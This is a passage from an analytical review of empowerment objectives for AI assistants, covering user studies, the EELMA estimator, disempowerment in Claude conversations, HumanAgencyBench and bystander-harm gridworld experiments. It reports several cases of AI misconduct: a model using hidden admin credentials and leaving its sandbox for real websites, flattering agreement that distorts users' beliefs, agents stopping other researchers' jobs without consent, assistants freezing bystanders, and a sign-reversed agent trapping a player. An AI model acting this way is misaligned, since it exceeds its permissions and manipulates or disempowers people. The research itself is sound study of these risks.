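In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes on it without help, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, with its output cut off after 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

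| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Would most enjoy using | 78% of people | 22% of people |
| Gave the more relevant suggestions | 61% of people | 39% of people |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

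The 78 percent who preferred Empower were 14 of 18 people. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which also allows for a preference for the other assistant, gives 0.031. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share who preferred Empower runs from 52 to 94 percent. People probably did prefer Empower, but the interval is too wide to tell by how large a margin. The difference in relevance was not significant (p = 0.240).

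People accepted Empower's suggestions at a rate 1.9 percentage points higher than the other assistant's, a relative increase of 31 percent, but they still passed over more than nine in ten. The p-value of 0.0002 is about what a test would give if it treated all of the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent. They came from only 18 people, so the real uncertainty is greater. Empower also made 38 percent fewer suggestions. Multiplying the averages gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. Empower reduced the number of suggestions each person had to ignore from about 312 to 191.

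That alone could explain why people enjoyed it more. Its suggestions were also about half as long, which leaves less to delete. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted 22 percent of the text they accepted from Empower and 16 percent of what they accepted from its rival. The study didn't compare Empower with an assistant whose suggestions were equally short or equally rare, or with one trained on the same programs in some other way. The simulated tests partly address this, but they can't show whether an assistant annoys people. Ellis and colleagues don't report how many people solved the problem with each assistant, or how fast, so the study measures what people liked and accepted, but not whether they had more control over the result.

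### Estimating influence from conversations

Empower scores a stretch of text by how predictable it is, without using what follows. Song and colleagues' estimator, EELMA, does use what follows, drawing on records of a language model acting over many turns, for example to browse a website. A pretrained text encoder turns each observation and action into a short list of numbers, and EELMA then subtracts one contrastive score from another, as ESR does.

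The encoder matters because text can describe one situation in many ways. A program that counts outcomes treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. When Song and colleagues reworded the descriptions in a gridworld, the typical error was 0.30 bits for counting and 0.05 bits for EELMA.

The estimate is meant to measure general ability without a list of tasks. On WebArena, a set of realistic websites, its rank correlation with the rewards earned by four language models was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four sites. On the fourth, a shop, there was no relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on moving around the site. Across all four sites, the correlation fell to 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the variety of states visited, did no better than 0.16. Four models are too few to say much about models in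 general.

The failures are more useful for judging the estimate. In 40 percent of its attempts at tasks on a copy of Reddit, one model went to outside websites such as the real Reddit, and it scored high on influence but low on the tasks. In a customer-service test called τ-bench, the estimate rose with ability for airline tasks. For retail tasks, the weakest models scored highest because they made up invalid commands that each returned a different error message, which gave them control over what appeared next but didn't help anyone.

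EELMA also picked out moments when a model gained access to something. Song and colleagues hid the login details for a shop's administration page, and GPT-4o found and used them in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. (The negative score is an artefact of the contrastive approximation.)

All of these figures measure the language model's influence, so an assistant that maximised them would be increasing its own power. To measure the user's power, an estimator would treat the user's messages as the actions and the assistant's replies as part of the environment's response. The future could not include the user's own messages, or each message would predict itself, as in Empower's derivation. It would have to be something the user cares about, such as the finished document or what happens after they send it. The estimator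 would also need data on what each user wanted from the start, since a lasting goal shapes both early messages and later results.

Even then, the choice of outcome could give the worse assistant a higher score. Suppose users arrive with one of four conspiracy theories, each equally common. An assistant that confirms whichever theory it hears gives users 2 bits of influence over its replies, while one that tells them all that the evidence is missing gives them none.

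### Why approval can't validate the estimate

Real conversations contain this pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition doesn't involve channel capacity, so a person can be fully empowered in this sense with very few options, or disempowered with a great many if they are deceived about them.

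It is seldom possible to tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues had a language model rate each conversation for its *potential* to disempower the user. Even the most common severe kind, in which the assistant might distort the user's view of reality, occurred in only 0.076 percent of conversations, and the usual mechanism was flattering agreement rather than fabrication. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

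They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, interactions with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, and this was consistent across subjects. Approval was also above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users showed signs, often expressions of regret, that they had acted against their values or accepted judgments that weren't their own. Some of these users had sent messages that the assistant drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me".

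The comparison shows that approval can be high while a person's beliefs are becoming less accurate, and that it tends to fall only once the person notices something is wrong. It doesn't prove that people prefer to be disempowered, because users choose whether to leave a rating, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

User approval is a weak check on any estimate of empowerment. Empowerment depends on what a person could have done, including things they never tried, but people rate only what they saw happen. A programmer who accepts a working solution may never learn that the assistant ruled out a better design three lines earlier. People also give ratings too soon to reflect a skill that fades over months, and they rate assistants partly on things unrelated to control, such as fewer interruptions. If 14 of 18 people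 prefer Empower, that is a good reason to build assistants that interrupt less, but people could have made the same choice whether the estimate behind it was right or wrong. A low rating wouldn't show that the estimate was wrong either, because people may dislike an assistant that leaves the hard decisions to them.

One alternative is to judge the assistant's behaviour instead of the user's satisfaction. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) argue that thumbs-up ratings are not enough and test assistants for six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, respecting the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. They test each behaviour with 500 simulated requests, and a language model deducts points from each answer for faults on a fixed list.

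The 25 models ranked differently depending on which aspect of agency was tested. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored 25 percent on respecting unusual values, the lowest of any developer. xAI's models did well where supporting the user mostly meant going along with them, and worst where it meant declining to make a decision or enter a relationship. Newer models were not reliably better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 percent on social boundaries, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent.

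These scores can't validate an empowerment estimate either, since they measure what an assistant said and not what the user could do afterwards. People also agree only weakly on the scores. When 468 people rated a sample of the answers, the agreement between one person and the average of the others was 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The language model's agreement with the average person was 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use the scores as a target. Still, the benchmark covers failures that Empower's estimate can't detect, such as continuing fluently from a mistaken assumption when asking a question would have helped the person more.

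Code allows a more direct check. Each time the assistant hands control to the person, a tester could replace the person's next line with the line to which the language model assigns the highest probability, leave the rest of the program unchanged and run it. The tester would do the same at randomly chosen lines. If the replacement changes what the program does more often after a handover than at the random lines, the assistant is stopping at decisions that matter. If it mostly changes variable names, the assistant is only stopping where people are hard to predict.

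## What happens to other people when one person is empowered

Most of the assistants described so far shared their world with one person. A robot in a hospital or an office works among many, and when it pushes a box out of one person's way, it may block someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, by Claire Yang and colleagues, studies how an assistant built to help one person, called the user, affects another, called the bystander.

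### Measuring the bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues start from the bystander's effective empowerment over the next few steps. They add it up over an episode, with discounting, to get $J_B(\pi_A)$, where $\pi_A$ is the assistant's policy. *Bystander disempowerment* is the fall in this total compared with a reference assistant:

$$D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A).$$

The reference assistant works in the same world with the same user and bystander. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

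The result depends heavily on the reference. Yang and colleagues use an assistant that acts at random and describe it as "no assistance", but a random assistant can do a lot of damage. In the earlier example, an assistant has the key to one of two doors. If a bystander uses both doors equally often, their effective empowerment is 1 bit when nobody touches the lock, 0.31 bits when a random assistant locks the door half the time, and 0.55 bits when a trained assistant locks it a quarter of the time. The trained assistant therefore raises the bystander's effective empowerment by 0.24 bits compared with the random one, but lowers it by 0.45 bits compared with no assistant.

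Using a random assistant as the reference can also make a trained assistant look worse. If a box traps the bystander in a corner, a random assistant will sometimes move it by accident. A trained assistant that leaves the box alone then counts as disempowering the bystander, who would have been just as stuck with no assistant.

### When the losses add up

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when disempowerment occurs. They call an action a *local tradeoff* if, compared with the reference, it raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ be the number of extra times the trained assistant takes such actions, with later ones discounted, and let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be the most the bystander can gain in other ways. The theorem states that

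$$\eta\,\delta_B>\epsilon_{\text{out}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad J_B(\pi_A)<J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough, the bystander loses empowerment overall. For example, five extra tradeoffs that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by 0.2 bits would outweigh other gains of less than 1 bit.

The idea is sound, but the proof counts some losses more than once. It measures each action's harm as everything the bystander loses from then on, including losses from the assistant's later actions, and then adds up these totals. Suppose an assistant gives the bystander 2 bits more than the reference would for one step, then keeps them 0.1 bits below the reference for ten steps, although it could stop at any time. Without discounting, the bystander gains 1 bit overall. But the proof counts the first decision to continue as a loss of 1 bit, the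 next as 0.9 and so on, so the first six decisions count as at least 0.5 each. Their total of at least 3 bits exceeds the gain of 2, so the theorem wrongly implies that the bystander loses overall.

The theorem can be fixed by measuring each action's harm as if the assistant behaved like the reference afterwards. Each decision in the example then counts as 0.1 bits of harm, and the total of 1 bit is correct. Making $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ large enough to absorb the double counting would also fix the theorem, but this is less useful because the theorem would then imply little more than that the bystander loses when losses exceed gains.

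### Four hundred layouts

The experiments use Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each plan a route to a goal square, and a new goal appears when they reach it. Boxes block the way, and the user starts hemmed in. Yang and colleagues generated 400 five-by-five layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach their goal. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

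| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are about 5 points, except for the highest rate, where the error is about 2. The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. Both assistants faced the same layouts, so the difference must come from what they learned to do. This supports the paper's claim that disempowerment isn't a fixed property of a place.

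The rates are hard to interpret on their own because the paper's definition counts any loss, however small. If the table applies that definition without a minimum size, an assistant whose effect on the bystander was pure chance would score about 50 percent. None of the rates for empowerment maximisation is significantly above that, and two are well below it. In those two rows, the bystander usually had more influence with the trained assistant than with the random one. The experiment therefore shows that helping one person can reduce another's control, but not that it usually does. The rates also don't measure the size of the losses, so a few severe losses could outweigh many small gains.

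Comparing rows is risky because the reference, a random assistant, also changes between them. A random assistant that can move any box is more disruptive than one that can only push the box beside it. In the last row, it also freezes the bystander at random. If one in ten of its actions were a freeze, the bystander would be frozen for more than a quarter of the time, making the reference easy for a trained assistant to beat.

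The estimate is simpler than the definition. With a horizon of three steps, the bystander takes each possible first action equally often while everyone else moves at random, and then everyone moves at random for two more steps. The score is how much the bystander's final position reveals about their first action. It depends on where everything is at the start, but not on what the trained assistant would do next. If an assistant waited by a door and shut it whenever the bystander approached, the score would fall only once the door was shut.

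### Why one assistant freezes the bystander

The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant freezes the bystander because it treats their movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment from rollouts in which the bystander moves at random. It therefore already expects the bystander to move, which they think removes the incentive to freeze them.

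This explanation is plausible but incomplete. According to the paper's appendix, the goal-inference assistant is given the user's goal, so it has nothing to infer. A simpler explanation is that a frozen bystander can't get in the user's way. That should also apply, more weakly, to the empowerment-maximising assistant. A bystander who moves at random can bump into the user and make the effects of the user's actions less predictable, as the crowd at the junction does. If the rollouts keep a frozen bystander still, freezing a nearby one should raise the user's score.

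Yang and colleagues didn't test their explanation by changing how the assistant models the bystander. If their explanation is right, an error in the assistant's model of human action protects the bystander, and correcting the error could remove that protection. If the assistant accurately predicted that a bystander would walk into the user's path, it would have more reason to freeze them than if it expected them to wander.

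### Blocking, narrowing and neglect

Yang and colleagues also looked at the layouts with the most disempowerment, where bystanders lost control in several other ways. For example, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them back moved boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. It did this when maximising the user's empowerment but not when it knew the user's goal, because knowing the goal gave it a reason to be somewhere more useful.

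An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them into a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. This wasn't a consistent strategy, since results varied widely between training runs. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, and the assistant left them there. The goal-inference assistant did more harm here than the empowerment assistant, which had at least some reason to open up the corner because the user's empowerment includes control over that part of the grid. In cases like this, an assistant judged against a random reference is blamed for doing nothing.

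Current AI agents can interfere with other people's work even when they have no empowerment objective. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each of several simulated researchers an agent and had the agents share a limited computing budget. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually completed more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, so a measure of the group's total output would have rewarded it. The study didn't measure empowerment, but it shows why a group total can hide what happens to individuals.

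### Adding the two people's empowerment

The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise $J_U+J_B$, the user's empowerment plus the bystander's, in 110 new layouts where people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The joint objective significantly raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly raised the bystander's reward and significantly lowered the user's.

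The comparison appears to be with the assistant that served only the user, so a rise doesn't mean that the bystander recovered everything they had lost. The user's loss is expected, because an assistant that divides its efforts can help each person less. In the one layout the paper shows in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues also note that the assistant would need to know which actions every bystander can take, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

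They credit the joint objective to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, but that paper instead treats all the agents' actions as one combined action and calculates a single channel capacity from it. For example, a staircase light may have a switch at each end, where flipping either switch changes the light. If two people decide at random whether to flip their switches, neither person's action alone reveals whether the light will be on, so each has 0 bits of effective empowerment. Together their actions determine it completely, so the combined measure is 1 bit. An assistant that maximised the combined measure could leave two people with collective control that neither could use alone.

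A plain sum has a different weakness, which is that it ignores how control is shared. It gives the same score to two people with 2 bits each as to one with 4 bits and one with none. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, had already tried several other ways to make an agent take account of people, using their expected future reward instead of their empowerment. The agent can give each person a separate weight, or consider only whoever is worst off. It can also compare each possible future with the starting state and count losses but not gains:

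$$\sum_{V}P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big).$$

Here $V$ is one possible measure of how much a state is worth to other people, $P(V)$ is its probability, $s_0$ is the starting state and $s'$ is the state the agent leaves behind. Applied to a bystander's empowerment, this rule would let an assistant focus on its user but discourage it from taking control away from anyone else. It would not penalize the assistant for leaving the trapped bystander in the corner, since they would be no worse off than at the start. Choosing a reference state therefore requires a moral judgment about whether that is right.

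### Giving more weight to people with less power

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that favours those who have least. If $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ in bits, by their goal-based measure, then the group's power is

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

$\xi$ sets the aversion to inequality. With $\xi=1$, someone who can reliably reach four goals has 2 bits and adds 1/4 to the sum, while someone who can reliably reach only one has 0 bits and adds 1. Because of the minus sign, a smaller sum means more power for the group.

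| User | Bystander | Plain sum | Group power, $\xi=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits | 0.68 bits |
| 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits | −0.09 bits |
| 10 bits | 1 bit | 11 bits | just under 1 bit |

The aversion is so strong that if both people start with 2 bits, even raising the user to 10 bits doesn't make up for taking 1 bit from the bystander (last row). The rule still allows transfers from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. If the bystander has 3 bits and the user has 1, moving a bit to the user raises the group's power from 0.68 to 1. For people with many options, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* gives the rule of thumb that taking one option from a person requires giving at least two to someone equally powerful, or at least five to someone with twice as many options.

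Heitzig and Potham want to protect a person's last choice between two options. With $\xi=1$, no gain to one other person who already has 1 bit can justify reducing someone from 1 bit to 0. But if three people have 1 bit each, removing one person's last choice raises the group's power if it leaves the other two with more than 2 bits each. To rule this out for $k$ other people, $\xi$ must be at least $\log_2(k+1)$, which is about 10 for a thousand people. At that setting, someone with 1 bit adds about a thousand times as much to the sum as someone with 2, so the assistant would attend almost entirely to the least powerful.

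The comparison also requires everyone's power to be on the same scale. Suppose a designer splits each of one person's goals into ten variants, all of which the person can attain. Their power rises by 3.3 bits and, with $\xi=1$, their weight in the sum falls to a tenth of what it was, although nothing in their life has changed. The assistant would then give priority to people whose goals the designer had described in less detail.

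Heitzig and Potham identify another risk that arises only with several people. A robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, such as that everyone will cooperate, if those beliefs helped people attain more of their goals. They suggest adding a penalty for this. Nobody appears to have tested the aggregation rule yet. The 2025 paper's only learning experiment had one robot and one simulated person, and the 2026 paper is theoretical.

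### Whom to empower

Heitzig and Potham's rule treats everyone alike, so an assistant that followed it would have no particular user. Someone who bought such a robot might find it helping a neighbour who has fewer options. Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest an alternative in which the assistant serves one person but may not take actions that are expected to reduce the group's long-term power. This is closer to what people expect from an assistant, but it protects only the group's total power, so the assistant could still reduce one bystander's power if another's gain made up for the loss.

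The designer also has to decide who is in the group. Every additional person adds a positive term to the sum, which lowers the group's power. Two people with 2 bits each have a group power of 1 bit, and a third person with 2 bits reduces it to 0.42. If births and deaths changed who was in the sum, the assistant would have a reason to discourage births, and a death could raise the group's power. The formula assumes a fixed group, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about population and who counts as human will arise on a large scale.

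The method that Myers and colleagues propose in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* can empower either one individual or everyone other than the assistant, treated as a single agent. They warn designers to take care over whose empowerment they maximise, because power has historically been unequally distributed. An assistant that serves whoever can afford it would tend to give more control to the people who already have most.

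They also point out that reversing the sign of the objective is trivial, and that someone could use the result to handicap political opponents. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* demonstrates the reversal in a game. The companion described earlier weighted the player's empowerment at 0.5, and the opponent in this paper weights it at −0.5. The opponent pushed the player into lava and blocked the way back. When the researchers gave it the ability to heal, it kept the player alive with too little health to escape, because it could still control a living player.

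An assistant can increase a person's empowerment without knowing what they want, and an agent built to minimise it could obstruct them without knowing their plans. A designer can reverse the sign of any objective, but an attacker usually has to know what someone's goal is to stop them from achieving it. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot plan for a small chance that its own objective will one day be reversed, which would discourage it from making people depend on it. This could limit the damage from a fault or a takeover, but it offers no protection against someone who builds a robot with the sign reversed from the start.
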